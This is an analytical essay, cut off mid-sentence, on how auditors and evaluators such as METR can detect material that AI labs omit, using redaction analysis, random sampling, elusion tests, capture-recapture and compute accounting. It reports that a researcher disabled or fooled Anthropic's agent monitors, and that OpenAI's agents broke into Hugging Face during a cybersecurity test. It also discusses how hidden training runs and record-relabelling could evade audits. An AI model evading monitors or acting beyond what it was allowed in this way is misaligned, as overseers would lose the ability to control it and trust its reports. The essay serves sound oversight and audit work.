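Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that disclosed only the confidential details the companies had approved. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement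 on earlier agreements.

METR could test some of this for itself. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it used four benchmarks to measure what the models could do without writing out their reasoning. If models need written reasoning for hard tasks, people who monitor that reasoning have a better chance of catching a dangerous plan. But the same part of the assessment relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Only a company can easily say which of its models is the most capable, because an outsider would need a list of all of them to check.

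METR also gave some weight to what it called noteworthy absences of evidence. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR learned of some incidents from public documents and its own tests, and of others from companies that reported them privately. If a company had left out the worst incident, METR would have counted its absence as reassuring. A completeness audit is meant to prevent this error.

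The companies may not have known of every incident. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An auditor can use the monitors' alerts as an independent list of incidents, but the list will lack anything the monitors missed.

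The public report opens with a statement from METR that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers, who could not otherwise know whether a redaction had hidden the main evidence. But METR can vouch only for material it saw, not for records that a company never showed it.

METR acknowledges that it decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention, and that it did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. It says its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

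### How a silent exit distorts the picture

METR also let companies withdraw for any reason, without the public being told, until they had approved the use of their confidential information in the report.

Suppose ten labs join a review of this kind, and three have a serious fault in how they monitor their models. Two of those three leave when they realize the findings will look bad.

| | Labs | Labs with the fault | Share |
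|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the review | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Left silently | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Appear in the report | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

The reviewers can now report that they found the fault in one of the eight labs they examined. Every sentence of the report is true, but a reader who assumes those eight are typical will underestimate how common the fault is by more than half. The missing antidepressant trials misled doctors in the same way.

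If the report disclosed that ten labs had joined and two had left, readers could work out that between one and three of the ten had the fault, without knowing which labs left or why. A public list of the reviews labs have begun would therefore remove much of the problem, as the FDA's list of trials did for Turner and colleagues.

Readers of the Frontier Risk Report cannot tell whether any company withdrew, because companies could do so silently. This option could affect a review even if no company used it, since reviewers who know that a lab can withdraw, and that months of work would be lost, have a reason to soften their findings. METR acknowledges that it offered the option because it wanted to keep good relationships. Abaluck's plan would avoid this problem for the largest labs, because they would have no right to withdraw.

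### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

A review can also start from a known event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR then investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

An investigator can check the lab's records against a known event. For example, the victim of a break-in normally has its own logs, and if they show an intrusion that is missing from the lab's logs, the lab's logs are incomplete. But the victim would have no record of what the agents wrote to one another before the attack, so if the lab's logs of those messages have gaps, the investigator may never find out.

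### Keeping material from the evaluator or from the public

A lab that withholds a record from an evaluator makes the evaluator's forecast less well informed. If the lab shows the evaluator the record but withholds it from the public, the forecast is unaffected, but outsiders can't check how the evaluator reached it.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of the company's research. The public version said that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of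 its indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Neither the public nor the private version was false, but a forecaster with only the public one might reasonably have treated 2 as a ceiling, while in the private one it was near the middle of the range. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

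In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which was far deeper than the access METR had in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

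METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public saw little of it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, roughly like the itemized list of withheld documents that one side in a lawsuit gives the other.

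The two Anthropic reviews suggest that labs may be willing to show more to an evaluator that can reveal less. In 2025, METR saw a modest amount of confidential material, and the public version of its review left out little of it. In 2026, METR saw much more but could publish a smaller share. The 2026 arrangement is better for forecast accuracy.

Heavy redaction could still indirectly leave an evaluator with incomplete information, because outsiders who read its report sometimes notice what it missed. For example, if the report says the evaluator studied three sets of tests for biological risk, a former employee who remembers a fourth can get in touch. If the lab has redacted that passage, the former employee can't tell that the evaluator missed one.

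Outside reviewers often need private access to verify AI developers' claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and asked whether the information released with each claim was enough to validate it. Only 21% were directly verifiable. Common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions, and no access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

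Abaluck's forecasting evaluators would tell the public even less than METR does, since they would produce only probabilities and sealed explanations. Former employees and rival scientists couldn't read those explanations, so someone at the regulator would have to read them closely.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

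The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab could take its secrets to another. They were discussing whether lab employees should observe the evaluators, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with the information that matters for judging risk. For example, Anthropic lists computing power among the commercially sensitive details it cannot share publicly, but an auditor needs that information to look for undisclosed training.

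Both measures could make omissions harder to find. An employee may be less willing to mention a troubling test with a colleague from management in the room. An evaluator who works at two labs may notice that one of them keeps a type of record that the other says does not exist.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Reuters's sources, both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. According to the same article, Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did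 not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. A right to approve reports by new firms is a form of control, and new firms have the least standing to resist it. But the dispute is entirely about what reaches the public. An evaluator could be completely free to publish and still not know whether the lab had shown it everything.

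### Four levels of assurance

These reviews can be compared against Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level adds to the access reviewers have at the level before. The costs are rough estimates, and the readiness dates are expectations from January 2026.

| Level | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system; a limited amount of confidential information; written assurances | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
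| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' internal workings; samples of logs; records of computing power; past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
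| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring; detailed accounts of computing power | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

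Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who correctly finds a lab's flagship product well controlled may still misjudge the company by missing a riskier system elsewhere. They call this portfolio blindness. A lab has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. AAL-1 audits are especially prone to this problem because they concentrate on one system.

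METR's 2025 review of Anthropic seems closest to AAL-1. METR had some material typical of AAL-2, such as the unredacted report, but relied heavily on what Anthropic said. The 2026 assessment at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 because it included weeks on site, interviews and data on computing power, although it covered only one subject. Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a forecasting evaluator that relied on such an audit would be protected only against a lab's carelessness.

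*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators still receive limited and often unverifiable information about models, and have days rather than weeks to test them. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels for ranking evaluations by how much access and information the evaluator receives. These levels would help a regulator specify what a lab must provide, but an evaluator could have the highest level of access to one model and never be told that another exists.

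For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues list several safeguards against omission:

- accounting for computing power, to see whether the lab has probably built a significant system that the auditors have not assessed
- random sampling of logs and of records showing how models were made
- structured comparisons of public and private documents
- protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for them

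METR's 2025 review used the third of these when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's report. It also touched on the fourth by asking about whistleblowers, but Anthropic's answer was its only evidence.

Brundage and colleagues add that when a lab refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, concluding that the material is probably unfavourable. They want a fair process for settling disagreements about this. An auditor could hardly have drawn an adverse inference in METR's four-lab pilot, because its terms allowed a lab that expected one to leave before the report came out.

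## How much missing material can random sampling reveal?

Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling as one safeguard against omissions, and its strength is unusually easy to calculate. Suppose a lab should have supplied 10,000 records, and an auditor needs ten minutes to look for each one in the package. Checking all of them would take nearly 1,700 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 50. A short formula gives the chance that the sample will include at least one missing record.

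### Drawing and checking the sample

The auditor starts from an independent list, such as the job records from the lab's computers. The lab then commits to its package by handing over a copy it can no longer change. The auditor picks records from the list only after that, using random numbers the lab cannot predict. If the lab knew the selection in advance, it could include those 300 records in the package and leave out any of the other 9,700.

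Auditors have to sample from the whole list. EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a standard for inspecting plant shipments for pests, warns against "tailgate inspection", which means examining only the easily reached part of the load. An auditor would make the same mistake by sampling only from the lab's best-organized database.

The auditor then looks for each selected record in the package and investigates any that are missing. Some will be missing for innocent reasons. A job may have crashed before it produced output, the list may contain the same test twice, or the lab may have declared the record on its list of withheld items. The auditor should confirm the reason with other evidence, such as the crash log, before accepting it.

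The opposite error is to accept a match too easily. Two tests of the same checkpoint on the same day may have almost identical names, and an auditor who mistakes one test's report for the other's won't notice that a report is missing. Matching by job number is safer than matching by title.

One confirmed omission in a sample of 300 suggests that about 33 of the 10,000 records are missing, but this estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to about 180. A lab therefore should not be able to resolve the finding by supplying only the record found missing. The auditor would need to draw a larger sample or check everything from the same team and period as the missing record.

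A sample drawn from the package itself, however large, reveals nothing about omissions, because a missing record can never come up in it.

### The chance of finding an omission

The probability that the sample includes at least one missing record is

$$P = 1 - \frac{C(N-K,\,n)}{C(N,\,n)}$$

where *N* is the number of records on the independent list, *K* is the number of those that are missing from the package, and *n* is the number the auditor draws. *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of different ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The bottom of the fraction therefore counts every possible sample, and the top counts the samples that contain no missing record. The fraction is the chance that the auditor sees nothing wrong.

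With 10,000 records on the list, 50 of them missing and a sample of 300, the fraction is about 0.22, so the auditor has a 78% chance of finding at least one omission. To reach 95%, the auditor needs to check about 580 records. The results for other numbers of missing records vary enormously:

| Records missing from 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
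|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 14% | about 4,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,588 |
| 50 | 78% | 581 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 148 |

If a lab has left out a single decisive memo, an auditor who randomly samples 300 of the lab's 10,000 documents has a 3% chance of finding it. The memo's importance does not make it more likely to be sampled.

The required sample grows much more slowly than the list. According to EPPO's tables, if 0.5% of the items are defective, an inspector needs a sample of 581 from a shipment of 10,000 and only 597 from a shipment of 200,000. This makes sampling attractive for a lab with a huge number of records. But 0.5% of 200,000 is 1,000 missing records, and a lab that wanted to hide something would rarely need to remove that many.

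Auditors can also lose much of this power by sampling whole folders instead of individual records. Suppose the 10,000 records are in 100 folders of 100, and all 50 missing records belong to one folder. An auditor who draws 300 individual records still has a 78% chance of finding at least one missing record. An auditor who checks three whole folders to save time has a 3% chance. EPPO likewise warns that inspectors are less likely to find pests that cluster together, which often happens when a shipment is packed straight after harvest.

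The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every missing record in the sample. If the auditor mistakes a similar record for the missing one one time in five, the chance of detection in the main example falls from 78% to about 70%.

### Reading a sample with no misses

Suppose the auditor checks 300 records and finds all of them in the package. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on how much could still be missing. If a sample of *n* records contains no misses, the 95% confidence interval for the missing share runs from zero to 3/*n*. Here the limit is 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 records.

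The rule follows from a simplified version of the detection formula. If a fraction *f* of the list is missing, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small values of *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. That guide also says researchers who detected no side effects should ask how thoroughly they looked, and the same advice applies to an auditor who found no misses.

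The limit means that if 100 or more records were missing, a sample of this size would have included at least one of them at least 95% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that fewer than 100 records are missing, but that chance also depends on what the auditor believed before sampling.

For example, suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the lab has removed 50 records, and otherwise assumes that nothing is missing. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of being clean if the suspicion is right, and is certain to be clean if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a clean sample should lower the suspicion from 10% to about 2.4%. But if the auditor has a 10% suspicion that the lab removed one memo, a clean sample is 97% likely even if the suspicion is right, so fifty hours of work lower it only to 9.7%.

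Tests of AI models have the same limit. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the largest factor by which one result can change a reasonable person's belief, given a fixed testing budget. For common harms, a modest-sized benchmark with no misbehavior is strong evidence of safety and can even outweigh a single reproduced failure. Below a certain rate of harm, no feasible number of test questions can provide such strong evidence. Kaur found eight existing test suites adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

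### Concentrating on the records that matter most

An auditor can make the audit more predictable by sorting the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 records concern serious incidents or tests of dangerous capabilities, and the other 9,800 are routine. A simple random sample of 300 would include six high-risk records on average, but could include three or nine by chance. A proportional stratified sample of the same size always includes six. Stratifying also lets the auditor report on each group, though it hardly changes the overall chance of finding an omission.

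Risk-weighted sampling changes it a lot, because the auditor deliberately checks a larger share of the records that matter most. Here the auditor could check all 200 high-risk records and spend the remaining 100 checks on routine ones:

| How the auditor uses 300 checks | Finds one memo missing from the high-risk group | Finds one memo missing from the routine group | Finds at least one of 50 records missing from the routine group |
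|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3% | 3% | 78% |
| Proportional strata: 6 high-risk, 294 routine | 3% | 3% | 78% |
| Risk-weighted: 200 high-risk, 100 routine | 100% | 1% | 40% |

If the lab omits records by accident, risk weighting is well worth the trade-off. The auditor is certain to find the missing memo if it belongs to the high-risk group, but is somewhat less able to detect sloppy record-keeping elsewhere.

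A lab that wants to hide the memo can guess these priorities. An employee might label an alarming virology test as a routine software check, which would reduce the auditor's chance of finding it from 100% to 1%, below the 3% of a simple random sample. If the lab knew the plan and could freely relabel any record, the auditor could guarantee at most a 3% chance of finding the memo, by checking the same share of both groups.

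Financial auditors face this problem too. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that when auditors focus on the accounts most likely to be wrong, managers can misstate the other accounts instead. In an experiment, participants playing managers did this. Participants playing auditors put more effort into the supposedly low-risk accounts if the experimenter first asked them to predict what managers would expect them to do.

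An auditor can respond by sorting records on features that are hard to fake, such as which team ran a test or how much a contractor charged for it. The auditor can also make the plan unpredictable, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the simple random and risk-weighted plans in the table. The chance of finding the memo is then about 52% if the lab left it in the high-risk group and 2% if the lab relabelled it. This is poor protection against a lab that relabels records well, but relabelling takes effort, may require several employees to cooperate, and leaves a false label that somebody could later discover.

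It may help to tell the lab that the auditor is trying to anticipate how it might evade the audit, without revealing the auditor's plan. The University of Alabama describes research in which managers were less likely to commit fraud after learning that auditors try to anticipate evasion.

### Sampling the documents that a search rejected

Internal messages are difficult to sample in this way because there is no independent list of the relevant ones, and any search terms will miss some. Lawyers check for missed documents with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents that the search did not return (the null set) and count how many are relevant. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

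In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required such a test. The case concerned the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder and probably involved millions of documents. The two sides had agreed on keyword searches, but the drug company objected to the cost of sampling the null set. The court found that the company had offered no evidence of this cost, and that the test was a reasonable way to check the production and proportionate to a case of that size.

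The plaintiffs had asked for a sample large enough to give 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which requires about 2,400 documents. This size is customary in legal discovery, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to the number 2,399 an "odd fixation". Even a 2% margin amounts to many documents when the null set is very large.

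A later patent case in the same court shows what can happen in practice. Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order by a court-appointed special master, describes how Deal Genius searched the email of five employees and produced 54 documents. It then had to test a null set of 590,706:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Deal Genius reads a random sample of the null set | 2 relevant documents among 2,397 |
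| Elusion rate | 0.08% |
| Favro applies this rate to the null set, which had since grown to 662,502 | About 530 relevant documents still missing |
| Deal Genius runs one more search, which O2COOL suggested | 28 more documents, all relevant |

Although the elusion rate was only 0.08%, the estimated 530 missed documents were almost ten times the 54 that Deal Genius had just produced. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on two documents. A 95% confidence interval for the original null set runs from roughly 60 to 1,800 missed documents. Favro mentions 2% as an example of a benchmark below which the two sides might agree to stop searching. Here, that benchmark would have allowed nearly 12,000 missed documents.

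None of the 28 documents from the extra search had been in the sample. This isn't surprising, though Favro took it as a reason to doubt the test. The sample covered about 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if Deal Genius did everything correctly. O2COOL found them because it knew two names that were likely to appear in relevant emails. An auditor of a lab should likewise follow up leads, such as a project's code name, in addition to drawing a random sample.

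Favro's more persuasive criticism was that the null set contained far too much irrelevant material. Deal Genius had collected two employees' entire mailboxes, though the order covered only about four years. Such padding makes the elusion rate look lower and each relevant document harder to find. A lab could do the same, perhaps unintentionally, by including millions of automatic notifications among its messages. The auditor should remove such material before drawing the sample.

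The elusion rate also leaves out how many relevant documents the search found. Lawyers account for this with recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search retrieved. Suppose a lab's search terms find 400 relevant messages, and an elusion test gives an estimate of 200 more in a null set of 100,000. The elusion rate is only 0.2%, but recall is 67%, so the evaluator would lack a third of the relevant messages. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than people suppose. A sample of that size may reveal a major failure, but it cannot guarantee that the search succeeded.

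In both lawsuits, the side that had searched the documents also read the sample. This would be a weak check on a lab, because employees who had judged a message irrelevant might do so again. An auditor could read the sample instead, or give the forecasting evaluator a much larger sample than lawyers could feasibly read.

Even a perfect elusion test covers only collected documents. In the Deal Genius case, emails belonging to one of the five employees had been lost, so no sample of the null set could have included them.

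### Estimating what two searches both missed

Capture-recapture estimates the number of unseen items from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many biological tests a lab has run. A keyword search of the lab's documents turns up 80 tests, and a search of contractors' invoices and equipment bookings turns up 60. Forty tests appear in both. The invoice search therefore found 40 of the 80 tests that the keyword search had found, or half. If it also found half of all the tests, its 60 tests imply a total of 120:

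$$\hat{N} = \frac{80 \times 60}{40} = 120$$

The two searches together found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different tests, so about 20 remain unseen.

| | Invoice search found it | Invoice search missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword search found it** | 40 | 40 |
| **Keyword search missed it** | 20 | About 20 (estimated) |

Random variation alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 105 to 134 tests, which would leave about 5 to 34 unseen. Still, the auditor can use the two searches together to estimate how many tests are missing, which is impossible from either search alone and doesn't require a complete list.

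The method assumes that finding a test in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other, and this is often false. Suppose the lab also ran 100 tests on an undeclared system, paid for them from a separate account and never mentioned them in its ordinary documents. Both searches miss all 100. The auditor still finds 80 tests in one search, 60 in the other and 40 in both, and so still estimates a total of 120 when the true total is 220.

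The estimate can also be wrong in less extreme cases. A large test with several authors and a formal report is easier to find by any method than an afternoon's experiment. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes the same problem in public health, where two surveys may both be more likely to include the more severe cases. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low. If one search instead covers chat and the other covers documents, the overlap may be small and the estimate too high.

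The strength of this dependence can be expressed as an odds ratio, which is the odds that the invoice search finds a test the keyword search found, divided by the odds that it finds a test the keyword search missed. An odds ratio of 1 means the searches are independent. In the example, the number of unseen tests is 20 times the odds ratio:

| Odds ratio | Unseen tests | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
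| 2 | 40 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 |

The auditor's three numbers (40, 40 and 20) fit every row equally well. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show more generally that models can fit the observed data identically and still give arbitrarily different totals, so any estimate requires an assumption that the data cannot test. They recommend stating the assumption openly, checking how the estimate changes under different assumptions, and not publishing an estimate if nobody can justify a suitable assumption.

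Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system, with 316 to 353 actions per run, and partway through each run shut down the software that carried two of the logs. The third source was the system's final state, which still showed many of the changes missing from the logs. A separate ledger kept the true count. On average, about 7% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three sources.

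The estimate from all three sources was typically within four actions of the true count, and its 95% interval contained that count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. If those count as failures, the interval succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, too few to establish the 90% success rate Theodoro had set as the target.

Without the final state, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, and its interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so their overlap gave little information about what both had missed.

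Theodoro also simulated subtler failures. In one, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The 95% interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time (25% in a repeat with different random draws), but it was barely wider than before, and nothing in the output showed that it was wrong. An auditor therefore has to judge from the design of the lab's systems whether two sources could have lost the same records.

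The live experiment used a single test system, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A lab that concealed a test would try to remove it from every source, and that dependence between sources makes the estimate too low. Auditors can best guard against this by comparing sources that are as different as possible, such as internal documents and a supplier's bills. They have good reason to keep looking if the estimate of unseen records is large, but a small estimate is weak evidence that the lab has hidden nothing.

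### How many omissions it takes to matter

Nuclear inspectors choose their sample sizes based on how much material someone would have to steal to make a bomb. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training text on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. Each contains an average of 5.2 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium like this, the IAEA treats 75 kg of uranium-235 as the amount that might be enough for a bomb. To get that much, a thief would need to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies.

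The inspectors therefore need to find one dummy among at least 15. The IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detection with this kind of material, and measuring five assemblies at random is enough. The approximate formula is

$$n \approx N\left(1 - \beta^{1/K}\right)$$

where *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. For the lab with 50 missing records and a 5% chance of failure, it gives 582, one more than the exact answer. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that, in all cases relevant to nuclear inspection, the approximation overshoots by at most three. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are easier to turn into a weapon, Geist gives a target of 90%.

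An auditor of a lab can ask the same question: how many records would the lab have to omit before the omission was material? Suppose the current forecast is 2% and the threshold for action is 10%. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio of each missing record, assuming that the records are independent and all point towards danger:

| Likelihood ratio of each missing record | Omissions needed to keep the forecast below 10% | Chance that a sample of 300 from 10,000 includes at least one |
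|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 14% |
| 1.1 | 18 | 42% |
| 1.03 | 58 | 83% |

Sampling works well in the bottom row, where the lab has to leave out dozens of records that each mean little. This might happen if a team forgot to connect one of its databases, or if a lab routinely dropped mildly unfavourable results. Sampling works badly in the top row because a single memo can contain enough evidence to change a decision, whereas no single fuel assembly contains enough uranium for a bomb. A 3% chance of detection might still deter a lab if the penalty were large enough, but it would seldom lead to a corrected forecast.

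If the missing memo is on the independent list and every record has a reliable number, the auditor doesn't need to sample to find it. Software can compare all 10,000 records with the package in minutes and is certain to find that the memo is missing. The auditor can then use random sampling only for checks that require judgement, such as whether a report includes the worst result of the test it describes, or whether a rejected message was relevant.

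Neither sampling nor a full comparison can find a memo that never reached the list.

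## Can compute accounts and tamper-evident records show that something is missing?

In compute accounting, an auditor works out how much computing power a lab had, subtracts the amount used by the work the lab has declared, and investigates the difference. A large difference suggests that the lab did something it has not declared, even if no document mentions it. Documents alone are harder to check for gaps this way, because an auditor can count a lab's chips but can't know in advance how many memos it should have written. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing power is easier to account for than data or algorithms, because AI chips are specialized and take up a lot of physical space.

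### A month of chip-hours

Suppose a lab has 100,000 AI chips and the audit covers 30 days. The chips could have run for 100,000 × 30 × 24 = 72 million chip-hours. The lab declares how it used them, and the auditor estimates how far off each figure might be:

| | Chip-hours (millions) | Standard error (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 72.0 | 0.5 |
| Declared training | −30.0 | 0.6 |
| Declared experiments and evaluations | −12.0 | 0.6 |
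| Customer use | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| Idle time and repairs | −6.0 | 0.5 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **3.0** | **1.5** |

The remainder is only 4% of the total, but 3 million chip-hours would be enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 14 times. This estimate is based on figures in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) and assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

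The remainder might also be nothing but measurement error. If the five errors are independent, their squares add up:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.5$$

The auditor might investigate any remainder above 1.645σ, or about 2.5 million chip-hours. An honest lab would exceed this limit 5% of the time. The remainder of 3 million is over the limit, so the auditor investigates.

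An undeclared run of exactly 2.5 million chip-hours would exceed the limit only half the time, because the errors are as likely to shrink the remainder as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of noticing the run, it has to be larger by another 1.645σ:

$$L = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma \approx 4.9 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

This is nearly 7% of what the lab's chips could do in a month. A test of dangerous capabilities that runs on eight chips for ten hours uses 80 chip-hours, about a millionth of the month's total. Compute accounts can therefore expose a large undeclared training run, but not a missing test result.

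Watching for longer helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. Over 12 such months, the auditor could notice a steady undeclared use of about 1.4 million chip-hours a month. But if a meter always reads 2% too high, a year's readings are no better than a month's. With the same percentage errors, a lab that grew to a million chips could have an undeclared run ten times as large before anyone was likely to notice.

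A lab can also use the same arithmetic to defend itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would let others verify all its declared jobs and show that together they use up the full capacity of its data centres. The total need not match exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data centre keep a registry of what its chips did, have a verifier re-run some of that work, and then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

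### Where the errors come from

Chip-hours are relatively easy to count. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. It is harder to check how many chip-hours the declared work needed, because a chip may work at less than 1% of its top speed or at around 90%, depending on the job, and no simple measurement can show which.

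One approach starts from the number of arithmetic operations in the declared work. The auditor can calculate this from the model and its data, and then estimate

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{top operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

where utilization is the share of the top speed that the chips achieve. The auditor should assume a fairly high utilization, since a low one would let the lab overstate how much chip time its declared work took. But a figure that is too high makes honest labs look suspicious. If the 30 million chip-hours of training in the example ran at 40% utilization and the auditor assumes 50%, the declared work explains only 24 million of them. The other 6 million would be twice the remainder that started the investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming only what is achievable in practice, and helping labs that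 fall short of it.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this works poorly by itself. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the precision of the numbers involved, so the same electricity reading is compatible with very different amounts of work. They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a reading could fail to rule out:

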